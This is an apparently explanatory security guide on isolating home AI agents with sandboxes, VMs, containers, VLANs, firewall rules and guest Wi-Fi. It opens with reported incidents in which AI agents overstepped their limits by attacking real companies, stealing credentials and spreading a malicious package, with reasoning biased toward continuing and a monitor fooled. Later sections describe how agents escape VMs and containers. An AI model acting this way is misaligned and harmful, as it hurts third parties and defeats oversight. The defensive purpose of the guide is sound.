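The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a fictional company's machine and retrieving a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models did not have to break through a barrier to get out.

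- In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages. Claude obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to enter more of that company's systems.
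- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, partly with login details from a page that the company had left exposed. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In the second case, Mythos 5 moved laterally in the usual sense, using a stolen credential to get from its foothold to further systems. It got into the security company, which it had not picked as a target, because the scanner ran the package. Across the three incidents, the models relied on basic weaknesses such as weak passwords and services that required no login. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

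At first Anthropic saw the incidents mainly as an operational failure, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. It later withdrew that reading and now thinks the models were reckless about possible harm and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

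Opus 4.7 responded better to information about permission, attacking much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A homeowner should therefore tell an agent which devices are off limits, although blocking the connection is much more effective. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been cut off from the internet as planned.

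### Why 3 in 141,006 is not a rate for home use

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. This rate is not a good estimate of the chance that an agent at home will break into something, because neither the incident count nor the run count suits that purpose.

The three incidents involved six runs, so counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts, where it found a fourth incident in August. That incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case of similar or greater severity. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million, about 3,000 times lower than six in 141,006. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a very large number of runs in which an incident was less likely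 or impossible, not because the models had become safer.

The rate was much higher in a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with a misconfiguration like the real one and no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. In the company's replications, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed this kind of behaviour about 30% of the time. These tests were designed to provoke the behaviour, so they do not measure the rate in ordinary use either.

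For a home, the relevant figure would be the number of harmful crossings per month by agents doing household tasks with the safeguards, permissions and network access that owners actually give them. The Anthropic runs differ on every point. The model had instructions to attack something, ran without the usual cyber safeguards and, in the incidents, worked actively for about 10 to 34 hours. A home agent's tasks are much safer, but it runs for months and may have real passwords from the start.

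### Criminals who use agents

Nobody intended the attacks described so far. Criminals also give agents a foothold or a target on purpose, and those cases are closer to what an owner faces if an outsider takes over the desktop.

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a ransom attack that Unit 42 investigated. The attacker entered a company's network through a publicly reachable interface, then had agents map the internal systems, search the source code and collect administrator credentials. The agents also obtained the master keys to the company's cloud AI systems. They used more than 50 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue in under 10 hours, without needing a previously unknown flaw. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the victim's security.

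Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks. If that means ten eight-hour working days, the agents took about an eighth of the working time. Some of the evidence for the agents' role comes from the attacker, who described the tools during ransom negotiations. The investigators also found scripts and notes consistent with AI use. Unit 42's parent company sells a service to defend against this type of attack.

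A broader review, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), followed on 24 November. It found that the agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the review's figures. Unit 42 tracked more than 10 campaigns between July and September, against targets including governments, manufacturers and schools. In every case the attackers first exploited a vulnerable web application to install a web shell, a small program that accepts commands through a website. They then handed the intrusion to an agent.

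In one campaign, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 active minutes, or one every 10 or 11 seconds. In another, the agent ran more than 8,000 commands over 12 days, or about one every two minutes. The slower campaign may have been just as dangerous, because an agent that keeps working for 12 days has time to try every saved password on every device it can reach.

Other reports suggest that the practice is spreading. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes breaches carried out with an open-source agent framework called Cairn. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives advice on containing intrusions that use similar frameworks. None of these reports gives the share of intrusions that involve agents.

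### How much of this applies to an agent at home

OpenAI argues that its products would behave very differently from the models in its ExploitGym test. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it gave a model the software and standing instructions of its coding agent, Codex. The model's tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also found that, in each run it checked, Codex's automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

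This is good evidence that ordinary use is much safer than the test was, but it comes from OpenAI, the model's developer, which created the measure after the event. The remaining risk also depends on the original rate, which a ratio does not show. One hundredth of 50% is one in 200, while one hundredth of 1% is one in 10,000. The reduction depends partly on OpenAI's own software and instructions, which an owner who connects the same model to OpenClaw does not get, though safeguards that run on OpenAI's servers may still apply.

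Safeguards that read a model's reasoning can also repeat the model's mistakes. Anthropic tested several monitors on its three original incidents. Its cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three, and the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the systems were simulated.

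The frequency of these incidents is therefore a poor guide to how often they would happen in a home, but similar routes exist there. Several steps needed an unknown flaw and considerable skill. Others needed only a token left in public, a login shared by many machines, or a permission wider than the job required. The close equivalents on the homeowner's desktop are the code token, the password that the file server shares with the camera, and the agent's right to change the backups. A criminal, a hijacked agent, or an agent trying too hard to finish a task can use these if it controls the desktop.

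Artifactory played the same role as the file server in the divided home network, where one exception for the desktop reopened a path to every other device. OpenAI has since reduced the destinations that such shared services can reach.

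## Virtual machines, containers and separate computers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a container through a known flaw in the Linux kernel, but they did not get past the isolation between Modal's customers. An owner who isolates an agent in this way needs to know which software enforces the isolation, how that software has failed, and what the agent can still reach even if the isolation works.

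### How each design handles a request

To read a disk or use a network, a program must send a request, known as a *system call*, to the operating system's kernel, which carries it out or refuses. For example, a command run by the agent would need system calls to open the family's tax records and then contact the camera.

In a *process sandbox*, the command runs as an ordinary program, and the desktop's own kernel checks each request against a set of rules. The rules might allow the command to open files only in one folder and forbid all network connections. On Linux, a filter called seccomp can also block whole types of system call. The command can escape if the kernel has an exploitable flaw or the rules leave a gap.

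In a container, the request goes to the same kernel, but the tax records are missing from the container's restricted view, so the command cannot request them. The host normally forwards the container's network traffic, so the command can still contact the camera unless a rule blocks it. Escaping the container requires a flaw in the kernel or in the *container runtime* (the program that sets up the restricted view), or a configuration that grants the container too much access.

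gVisor, an open-source program from Google, adds an intercepting kernel to a container. It receives the command's system calls and handles most of them itself, including the work of preparing network traffic. It makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel, and a seccomp filter enforces that limit. An attacker normally has to exploit a flaw in gVisor first and then another in the host's kernel.

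A small VM, or *microVM*, has its own kernel. If an agent inside it tries to open the tax records, the kernel checks a virtual disk that doesn't contain them. If the agent tries to reach the camera, the kernel sends the traffic to a virtual network card, and the host forwards it. Amazon's Firecracker runs such VMs with very few virtual devices. To escape, an attacker usually has to take over the VM's kernel and then exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, a virtual device, or the part of the host that handles the VM's traffic.

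The processor also keeps the VM's memory separate, using a table that translates the VM's memory addresses into real ones. The VM can't address any memory that isn't in the table. VMs can safely share some memory to save space. Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains that a VM gets its own copy of a shared page as soon as it writes to that page.

A full VM handles both requests in the same way but has many more virtual devices, such as a display, sound card and USB ports. Each device depends on host software that processes data from the VM, and any of that software could contain a flaw.

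### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic uses three of these designs. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the code's files last for one session. The code has no access to the user's computer, so an escape would mainly threaten Anthropic and its other customers.

Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine in a process sandbox that lets commands read files, limits writing to the project folder and blocks network access by default. Commands can read widely, including any secrets on the machine, so the network block is important for stopping them from sending those secrets out. A program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can let a command run outside the sandbox.

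Claude Cowork uses a full VM on the user's computer because it is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge shell commands. At first the agent's loop also ran inside the VM, and no program outside had the authority to make exceptions. But Cowork was unusable if the VM failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal. Anthropic also moved local tool servers outside, where they run like any other program the user installs.

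Anthropic found that established isolation software (the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor) held up, but a proxy it had written itself failed by letting data leave through an approved address. Its engineers point out that capable attackers have been testing the established tools for far longer than agents have existed. The finding comes from one company and covers only the failures it knew about.

In July 2026, security researchers at Accomplish AI demonstrated another failure around the hypervisor. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that Cowork's VM had a writable connection to the Mac's whole file system, which only the VM's administrator was supposed to use. A flaw in the VM's Linux kernel let an ordinary session gain administrator rights. The agent could then read and change any file the logged-in user could, including SSH keys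 and cloud credentials.

Anthropic had described the VM as exposing only the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder. That was true only while the VM's kernel blocked the agent from the other files the Mac shared with the VM. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms, but only two operate outside that kernel and would still work if it failed. If the Mac had shared only the workspace, administrator rights inside the VM would not have exposed the other files.

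Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally had been exposed. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, although the next version ran in the cloud by default. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* says local users remained exposed in late July. The Linux developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, so it was no longer a "zero-day" (a flaw with no fix yet). But the fix does not protect a VM until the kernel inside it is updated, and an owner may be unable to do that when the VM comes packaged with an app.

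### What security software on the host cannot see

Many companies use *endpoint detection and response* (EDR), software that monitors the programs on a computer for signs of an intrusion. On a computer with Cowork, the VM appears to EDR as a single process, and EDR cannot inspect the programs inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

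An intruder could also use the VM to hide. *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes several versions of Cowork that did not check the contents of the VM's disk for tampering. Malicious code already running under the Mac user's account could change the disk and run again whenever the VM started. This gave the code little extra access, since it could already read the user's files, but EDR on the Mac would probably have missed what it did inside the VM.

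The host can record a virtual machine's network connections and any changes to shared folders. These records would show, for example, that the VM contacted a file server at 3am, but not which program inside the VM was responsible. An owner who needs to identify the program has to collect logs inside the VM too.

### Escapes from virtual machines

The clearest evidence that criminals use VM escapes concerns VMware ESXi, a hypervisor that companies use to run many servers on one physical machine. VMware's owner, Broadcom, disclosed several flaws on 4 March 2025. CERT-EU's *Several Vulnerabilities in VMware Products* (2025) warned that an attacker with access to a VM could run code on the host, and that attackers were already exploiting the flaws.

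Huntress' *The Great VM Escape* describes an intrusion in December 2025 in which the attacker deployed ESXi exploits, probably after entering through a company VPN. Evidence in the attacker's tools suggests someone built them more than a year before Broadcom disclosed the flaws. SecurityWeek reports the tools supported 155 builds of ESXi. On 8 January 2026, ten months after the disclosure, more than 30,000 ESXi installations reachable from the internet might still have been vulnerable. Arete's *2025 VMware ESXi Vulnerability Exploited by Ransomware Groups* reports that ransomware groups were also using one of the flaws.

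Few homes run ESXi, but many Linux computers use KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel. In 2026, researchers disclosed several ways to escape from KVM-based VMs. In June, *Арендовал виртуалку* (Antipov, 2026) reported on ITScape, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for two years and could give someone who rented a VM control of the physical server.

The October flaw, PwnEscape, affected the small VMs that the cloud company Vercel uses to run customers' code. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) explains that the fault was in the host kernel's networking code, not in Firecracker. A researcher showed on Vercel's live service that a VM could read the host's memory, about 32 bytes per network packet. Copying a gigabyte would take about 31 million packets, but a password or key is far smaller. The researcher gained full control of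 a host only in a laboratory.

In November, researchers used a VM rented from the cloud provider DigitalOcean to read about 127 GB of memory from one of its servers. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) notes that such memory can include that of other customers' VMs. The KVM flaw broke the link between a VM and its memory table. A 2022 security fix introduced the flaw, which remained in Linux for almost four years.

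The flaw affects only computers with AMD processors on which a VM can run other VMs inside itself, a feature called nested virtualization. Owners who do not need the feature can switch it off. The Linux kernel team rated the danger 8.8 out of 10, while Red Hat, which expected only crashes, gave it a preliminary 5.6. There were no reports of attackers using the October or November flaw.

Agents can also find ways to escape from VMs. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a preview version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber was instructed to escape from an ordinary Linux VM and did so three times, even after the tester updated the host's software. According to SC Media, one of the weak points was the component that connects the VM to the network. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes the tester's warning that even a virtual display gives an attacker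 more to exploit. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment but also had vulnerabilities.

This result qualifies Anthropic's finding that hypervisors held up. Anthropic was describing its own products, while the tester gave a specialised model the single task of breaking out and let it work for hours. An agent that files documents isn't told to break out, but an attacker who hijacked it could give it that instruction. The test therefore supports removing virtual devices that the agent does not need, but it does not show how often a home VM would fail.

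### Escapes from containers

iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues that people should stop running untrusted code on a shared kernel, because flaws that allow an escape now appear so often. CyberMaterial reports that a contest called Zeroday Cloud paid $320,000 for 11 previously unknown flaws, and one of them allowed an escape from a container through the Linux kernel.

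Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that leading models can reliably break out of misconfigured containers. They cite a survey of more than 200 vulnerabilities across container software, including in runtimes and the tools that manage many containers at once. They also quote advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which treats a hypervisor as the minimum and recommends using a container inside the VM to remove privileges the code does not need.

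Running the container inside a VM is worthwhile even though VMs sometimes fail too, because an attacker who escapes from the container still has to escape from the VM. The attacker can get past both layers at once only by reaching a host flaw from inside the container, and the October networking flaw shows that an ordinary network connection is sometimes enough to do that.

### Counts of escapes and rates of escape

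Pwn2Own, a contest run by the security company Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, provides one of the few yearly counts of working exploits. Zero Day Initiative (2026) paid $523,000 for 24 previously unknown flaws on the first day of the 2026 contest in Berlin. securitypointbreak (2026) gives these totals:

| Berlin contest | Previously unknown flaws | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 29 | $1,078,750 |
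| 2026 | 47 | $1,298,250 |

The number of flaws at Pwn2Own rose by 62%, but that number covers all the products in the contest, including Windows 11, and is not a count of VM escapes. Hypervisors have been among the targets. VMware flaws earned contestants $340,000 at an earlier Pwn2Own, according to SecurityWeek. The results also depend on the prizes and the rules. In 2026, one contestant could not get an exploit of OpenAI's Codex to work within the time limit, so the attempt counted as a failure even though the flaw may be real.

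An owner would need a rate, such as escapes per million hours that VMs spend under attack, but nobody knows the total hours. Cloud providers know how long their VMs run, but not how much of that time someone inside is trying to escape.

Without that number, we can't rule out that the rate of escapes is falling while the count rises. Suppose, using invented figures, that there were two escapes in one million hours under attack in the first year and six in ten million hours in the second. The count would triple while the rate fell from 2 to 0.6 per million hours. The count can also rise because people search harder. In August 2026, Vercel offered $1 million in a challenge to break its sandbox, and the challenge led to the discovery of PwnEscape.

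The number of escapes is uncertain too. The ESXi tools may have existed for more than a year before anyone outside their developer's circle knew about the flaws. No guidance exists on how to detect past attempts to exploit the November KVM flaw, so an earlier attack could have left no sign an owner would recognise.

A record with no escapes is limited evidence that a VM can contain an attacker. If a VM goes *n* hours under attack without an escape, and the chance of escape is the same in every hour, that chance could still be as high as about 3/*n* per hour, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 hours, that is 0.3% per hour. A home VM that has run for a year without trouble may never have been attacked, and then its record is no evidence of how well it would resist an attack.

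### Ways out that need no escape

Even a VM that works perfectly can expose the host through features its owner switched on, such as shared folders. According to the documentation for crosvm, a program that runs VMs, a file placed in the shared folder inside the VM appears on the host, and vice versa. A hijacked agent could therefore plant a malicious file in that folder, as it could on the file server.

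The owner should share one dedicated folder and make that folder read-only if the agent does not need to write, but never share the whole home folder. A link inside an approved folder can point to a file elsewhere, so Anthropic advises that the software enforcing the limit follow the link before checking whether the location is allowed. Vulners' *CVE-2026-7875 NanoClaw Host/Container Filesystem Boundary Vulnerability via Outbound Attachment Handling* records a similar failure in NanoClaw, an agent program that uses containers. A hijacked agent could read host files outside the folder meant for its outgoing attachments.

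Many VM programs can also share the clipboard with the host. If the owner copies the file server's password from a password manager, software in the VM may be able to read it or replace it before the owner pastes it. The agent rarely needs this feature, so the owner can switch it off.

A *control socket* is a local connection through which programs send commands to a service. A program that can use the control socket of Docker, a widely used container system, may be able to start a new container with access to the host's files. Making the socket available inside an agent's container can therefore give the agent control of the host.

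Access to Docker also defeated the sandbox in the AI code editor Cursor. Rapid7 describes a flaw in Cursor versions before 3.0.0 for macOS that affected users who had Docker Desktop and a related tool. A sandboxed agent could use Docker as a confused deputy by having Docker Desktop start a privileged container, then read and change the user's home folder and run commands on the Mac without another permission prompt.

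### Network modes

Vercel warns that an agent does not need to break out of its VM if the owner has overlooked one network path. Even a deliberate filter can have a gap. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR found one in Vercel's own sandbox. In a home, the overlooked path is often the VM's ordinary network connection.

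VM programs usually offer several network modes, though their names vary. The table assumes a flat home network and no extra firewall rules.

| Mode | How the VM connects | Can the VM contact the camera? | Can other home devices contact the VM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridged | As a separate device with its own address on the home network | Yes | Yes |
| NAT, a common default | Through the host, using the host's address | Usually | Not normally |
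| Host-only | Through a private link to the host | Not unless the host forwards traffic | Only the host can |
| No network | It has no network card | No | No |

NAT mode can make a VM seem more isolated than it is. Like the router's NAT, it blocks incoming connections, in this case from the home to the VM, but the owner is worried about connections from the VM to the home. In the flat home with 12 devices, an agent in a NAT-mode VM on the desktop can usually contact the other 11, and often services on the desktop as well, so its exposure ratio is still 100%.

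The owner can add a firewall rule on the desktop that lets the VM use the internet but blocks the home network's private addresses. An intruder with administrator rights inside the VM cannot remove the rule, because it is outside the VM. An intruder who escapes to the desktop may be able to remove it, so a second rule on the router is useful.

NAT makes that second rule harder to write, because the VM's traffic reaches the router with the desktop's address. A bridged VM has its own address, which lets the owner put it on a separate VLAN, but until the owner does so, it is visible to every device in the house. In either mode, the owner should test the rules by trying to reach the camera and file server from inside the VM.

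### A separate computer

A separate physical computer shares no kernel, memory or hypervisor with the owner's laptop, so none of the VM escapes above would take an agent from one to the other. An intruder would need another route, such as the network, an online account, a USB drive or a shared file.

The homeowner's spare desktop is already a separate computer, but it can reach every device in the house. Buying another computer for the agent would not change this if it used the same network. The owner should also erase a former family computer before the agent uses it and not sign in to a browser account that would copy the family's passwords back.

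After an intrusion, the owner can delete a VM and start again from a clean copy in minutes, provided that the intruder did not reach the host. Cleaning a separate computer usually means reinstalling everything. However, security software on a separate computer can monitor the agent's programs directly, although an intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch it off.

An owner can combine the designs by running the agent in a VM on the spare desktop and keeping the credential broker outside the VM. An intruder in the VM would then have to escape it to steal the broker's stored secrets. An escape would expose the desktop and those secrets. If the VM ran on the work laptop instead, an escape would also expose the employer's files. The owner would have to power a second machine and keep it updated, including its host kernel, where several of the 2026 flaws were. The work laptop and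 file server would still need protection from the desktop, because an intruder who escaped from the VM could connect to them over the home network.

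## VLANs and guest Wi-Fi

On a flat network, the desktop's traffic to other household devices bypasses the router's firewall. Putting the desktop on its own VLAN sends that traffic through the router, where a firewall rule can block it.

### One packet from the desktop to the file server

Suppose the owner puts the desktop on VLAN 20 and leaves the file server on VLAN 10 with the rest of the household. Each VLAN has its own range of private addresses. When the agent tries to open the file server, the packet takes this route:

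1. The server's address is outside the desktop's own range, so the desktop sends the packet to the router instead of directly to the server.
2. The packet enters the switch through a port that the owner has assigned to VLAN 20. The switch adds a tag, a short label containing the number 20, and passes the packet to the router. On Wi-Fi, the access point adds the tag instead, and the number depends on which network name the desktop joined.
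3. The router reads the tag, looks up the server's address and finds it on VLAN 10.
4. The router's firewall compares the packet with its rules. If a rule refuses the packet, the router drops it and the server receives nothing.
5. If the rules allow the packet, the router sends it back to the switch with the tag 10. The switch removes the tag and delivers the packet to the server.

The separation depends on step 4, because many routers forward packets between VLANs unless a rule forbids it. Without that rule, the desktop would no longer receive the announcements that household devices broadcast, but it could still connect to the file server, camera and laptop by address, so its exposure ratio would still be 100%.

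*Implementing Network and Client Isolation in UniFi*, a guide from the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, describes two separate steps. The owner assigns devices to VLANs, then has to turn on a setting called Network Isolation, which creates the firewall rules that block traffic between the VLANs.

Organisations sometimes create a VLAN without adequately restricting the traffic that can reach it. CISA (2025) and the US Coast Guard searched a critical infrastructure organisation's network and found no intruders, but they did find insufficient segmentation between its office and industrial systems. The industrial control system had its own VLAN, but according to the finding quoted by AFCEA, a defence and technology association, ordinary user accounts could reach it directly from office computers.

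### A minimal rule set

The following rules let the agent use the internet and let the household manage the desktop. The router starts at the top and applies the first rule that matches.

| Rule | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either end of a connection the firewall has already allowed | The other end | Allow |
| 2 | Agent VLAN | Router, to get an address or look up a name | Allow |
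| 3 | Agent VLAN | Router, for anything else | Refuse |
| 4 | Agent VLAN | Any other local network | Refuse |
| 5 | Agent VLAN | Internet | Allow |
| 6 | Home network | Agent VLAN | Allow |
| 7 | Anywhere else | Agent VLAN | Refuse |

Rule 3 protects the router's settings page, where an intruder with the password could delete all the other rules. A router usually has a separate address on each VLAN, so the rule has to cover all of them. The rule also stops the desktop from using Universal Plug and Play to let in connections from the internet. The owner should define rule 4 by network, not by a list of private addresses, because such a list can miss the addresses that many devices also have under IPv6, the newer addressing system.

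Three attempts to connect show how the rules work:

| Attempt | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The desktop tries to open the file server | 4 | Refused |
| The desktop tries to open the router's settings page | 3 | Refused |
| The family laptop logs in to the desktop | 6, then 1 for the replies | Allowed |

In the third case, an intruder on the desktop can reply over connections the laptop opens but cannot open a new connection to it. The login still carries some risk, because the intruder could record what the owner types or send a reply that exploits a flaw in the laptop's software.

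These rules also stop the agent from saving documents on the file server. The owner can instead have the server collect finished documents from the desktop. Rule 6 allows this, so rule 4 needs no exception, although a collected file could still be malicious.

### Mistakes in firewall rules

Professionals often get firewall rules wrong. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2004) checked 37 sets of company firewall rules from 2000 and 2001 for 12 types of error. Nine of the types appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and all but one firewall had at least two.

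Two of the 12 errors would also defeat the agent's rule set. The first is omitting a rule that protects the firewall itself, as rule 3 does. The second is allowing outgoing traffic to "any" destination when the owner means the internet. "Any" includes the other internal networks, so if rule 5 used it and came before rule 4, the desktop could connect to the file server. This was one of the two most common errors, although Wool acknowledges that other rules can make such a rule safe, as rule 4 does when it comes first.

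A later and larger study, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010), examined 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005 for 36 possible errors. The rule sets were for firewalls from two manufacturers. More than 60% contained a rule that allowed any service to any destination, and 42% let in Windows file-sharing services from outside. Rule sets for newer versions of the firewall software did not have fewer errors.

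More complex rule sets had more errors. For one manufacturer's firewalls, Wool defines complexity (FC) as the number of rules multiplied by the number of network connections, plus the number of named addresses and networks that the rules use. The expected number of errors is roughly

errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10

A rule set with a complexity of 1,000 should have about 14 of the 36 errors. The agent's rule set has seven rules, three network connections and three named networks or addresses. Its complexity is 7 × 3 + 3 = 24, for which the formula gives about one error. This low estimate is a reason to keep the rule set short, but testing is still worthwhile because the 2004 study also found small rule sets with six or more errors.

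These measurements come from real firewalls, but they are about 20 years old. The firewalls belonged to companies that had chosen to have their rules audited, so the rules may have been worse than most. Wool also co-founded the company that sells the audit software. The results give more reason to test the rules than to assume any particular error rate for a home today.

A correct rule can also fail because of a flaw in the firewall. *Security information*, a list of security notices from the German manufacturer LANCOM Systems, describes one that let unwanted traffic through in certain configurations. LANCOM fixed the flaw after a customer reported it.

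### Exceptions for printers and casting

Phones find a television through broadcasts that do not cross between VLANs, so if a family moves its television to a separate VLAN, their phones can no longer find it. The owner can turn on a feature that repeats these broadcasts on both VLANs, then add a firewall rule that lets the phones connect.

The repeated announcements only reveal that a device exists. The firewall rule controls access, so its direction and how much it allows matter. A rule can let the phones open connections to the television but not the reverse. Some casting and speaker systems, however, open a new connection back to the phone, which rule 1 does not cover. An owner who can't find the right setting may then allow all traffic in both directions, which removes the separation for those devices.

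A printer shared by the agent and the family creates the same indirect path as the shared file server. The agent's exception should cover only the printing service, and another rule should stop the printer from opening connections to the home network. Wool's studies did not cover homes, so they don't measure how often household exceptions are too broad.

### What guest Wi-Fi and client isolation promise

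A guest network is a second Wi-Fi network that a home router broadcasts, with its own name and password. It is meant to let visitors use the internet without reaching the household's devices. If the router has no VLAN settings, the guest network is the easiest place to put the agent's desktop.

The desktop would then share a network with visitors' phones and perhaps cheap gadgets. Client isolation is supposed to prevent these devices from reading each other's traffic or sending each other anything, even though they use the same access point.

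The Wi-Fi standard does not define client isolation, so each manufacturer decides what it covers. WatchGuard's *About AP Client Isolation* warns that on several of the company's older models, devices can still reach each other if they are connected to different access points. Many networks do not use isolation. *Off-Path TCP Hijacking in Wi-Fi Networks* (2024) tested attacks on 80 real networks and found isolation switched on in 11.

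### How AirSnitch gets past client isolation

*AirSnitch* (Zhou, Pu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February, describes a set of attacks on client isolation and traces them to three kinds of weakness.

Each device has its own key for private traffic, but all devices on a Wi-Fi network usually share another key for broadcasts. A hostile device can use the shared key to send data directly to another device over the air, so the access point cannot block it. macOS, iOS and Android accepted such data in every test. On home networks, everyone also uses the same password. Under WPA2, the older of the two current Wi-Fi security standards, someone who knows the password and records a device joining the network can work out that device's private key. The newer WPA3 prevents this, but an attacker who knows the password can still set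 up a copy of the access point and lure devices to it.

Many access points isolate devices from each other at only one level. They block data sent directly between two devices but accept the same data if the sender addresses it to the router, which then forwards it to the other device. A VLAN without a firewall rule has the same gap.

An access point identifies devices and directs their traffic by hardware address, which a device can change. A hostile device can therefore receive traffic meant for the router or another device by claiming its address.

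The researchers tested 11 products with isolation switched on. Five were home routers from Netgear, Tenda, D-Link, TP-Link and ASUS, and two were the open-source router systems DD-WRT and OpenWrt. The other four were business-grade devices, two from Ubiquiti and one each from Cisco and LANCOM. Every product failed at least one test. The table counts a product if at least one method from the paper's comparison of all 11 worked on it.

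| What a hostile device could do | To a device on the same main network | From the guest network to the main network |
|---|---|---|
| Send traffic to it | 11 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Intercept its traffic by claiming an address | 10 of 11 | 6 of 11 |

OpenWrt was the only product that resisted this method of interception within one network, but the attack on the shared WPA2 password worked on all seven home systems, including OpenWrt.

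The right-hand column matters most to an owner who has put the agent on the guest network. An intruder there could send traffic to the family's devices on seven of the eleven products, the exceptions being DD-WRT, OpenWrt and the two Ubiquiti routers. The recommended guest settings for DD-WRT and OpenWrt put guests on a separate internal switch, which also blocked interception. Tenda's router prevented most interception by not allowing one hardware address to join two networks at once.

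In a complete attack on the Netgear router, a device on the guest network took about two seconds to place itself between a computer on the main network and the internet. The victim was streaming a video and noticed no serious delay. The researchers also tested two university networks, where each user has a personal login. From the open guest network, they intercepted traffic going to their own device on the protected network.

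Isolation failed on many of the products tested, but the counts are not a reliable estimate of how often it fails in homes. The sample was small, with eleven products that were not chosen at random, and the researchers ran the home routers as plain access points behind a separate router. In a home where one device does both jobs, its firewall might block some of the attacks between guest and main networks, or its isolation might fail in other ways.

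### What an attacker needs

All the attacks require a device within radio range that has joined one of the Wi-Fi networks. Manufacturers therefore describe them as insider attacks. But a remote intruder who controls the agent's desktop already has such a device. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, likewise counts a compromised smart device among the possible attackers. The intruder would usually also need administrator rights on the desktop to send forged traffic.

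Intercepting traffic does not break the encryption that most websites use. The intruder could still see which sites a device contacts and read or change any unencrypted traffic, which is more common with local devices such as cameras and file servers. Zhou and colleagues cite Google figures showing that 6% of pages on Windows and 20% on Linux still load without encryption.

A former family computer may also have the main Wi-Fi password saved. An intruder could use it to switch from the guest network to the main one without exploiting a vulnerability. The owner should change the main password after moving the desktop, or remove the desktop's Wi-Fi adapter and connect it by cable to a switch port on the agent's VLAN.

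### Manufacturers' replies and fixes

Cisco argues that the attacks exploit no flaw in the Wi-Fi standard or in its products, and that they would probably fail on a company network with layered defences. It also says the researchers used no monitoring, which would normally report two devices with the same address. The university results weaken the claim about company networks, because they came from working networks, but they do not address the point about monitoring. Cisco accepts that home devices, which combine all the functions in one box, are more prone to poor isolation. It calls client isolation "a localized feature rather than a comprehensive security boundary".

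Several manufacturers recommend VLANs. Juniper Mist's *AirSnitch Overview* states that putting trusted and untrusted users on different VLANs stops almost all the attacks, except those that abuse the shared broadcast key. LANCOM recommends combining VLANs with firewall rules that block traffic between them. Zhou and colleagues report that LANCOM has also added an option to give each device a different broadcast key.

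The researchers tested the VLAN defence on one access point, the TP-Link EAP613, and it stopped all their techniques. This result can be reconciled with Juniper's exception because each Wi-Fi network name normally has its own broadcast key, so an intruder who knows only the guest password cannot obtain the main network's key. Users in a forum discussion, *Understanding AirSnitch vulnerabilities for openwrt guest networks*, point out that devices on the same VLAN and network name are still exposed to each other.

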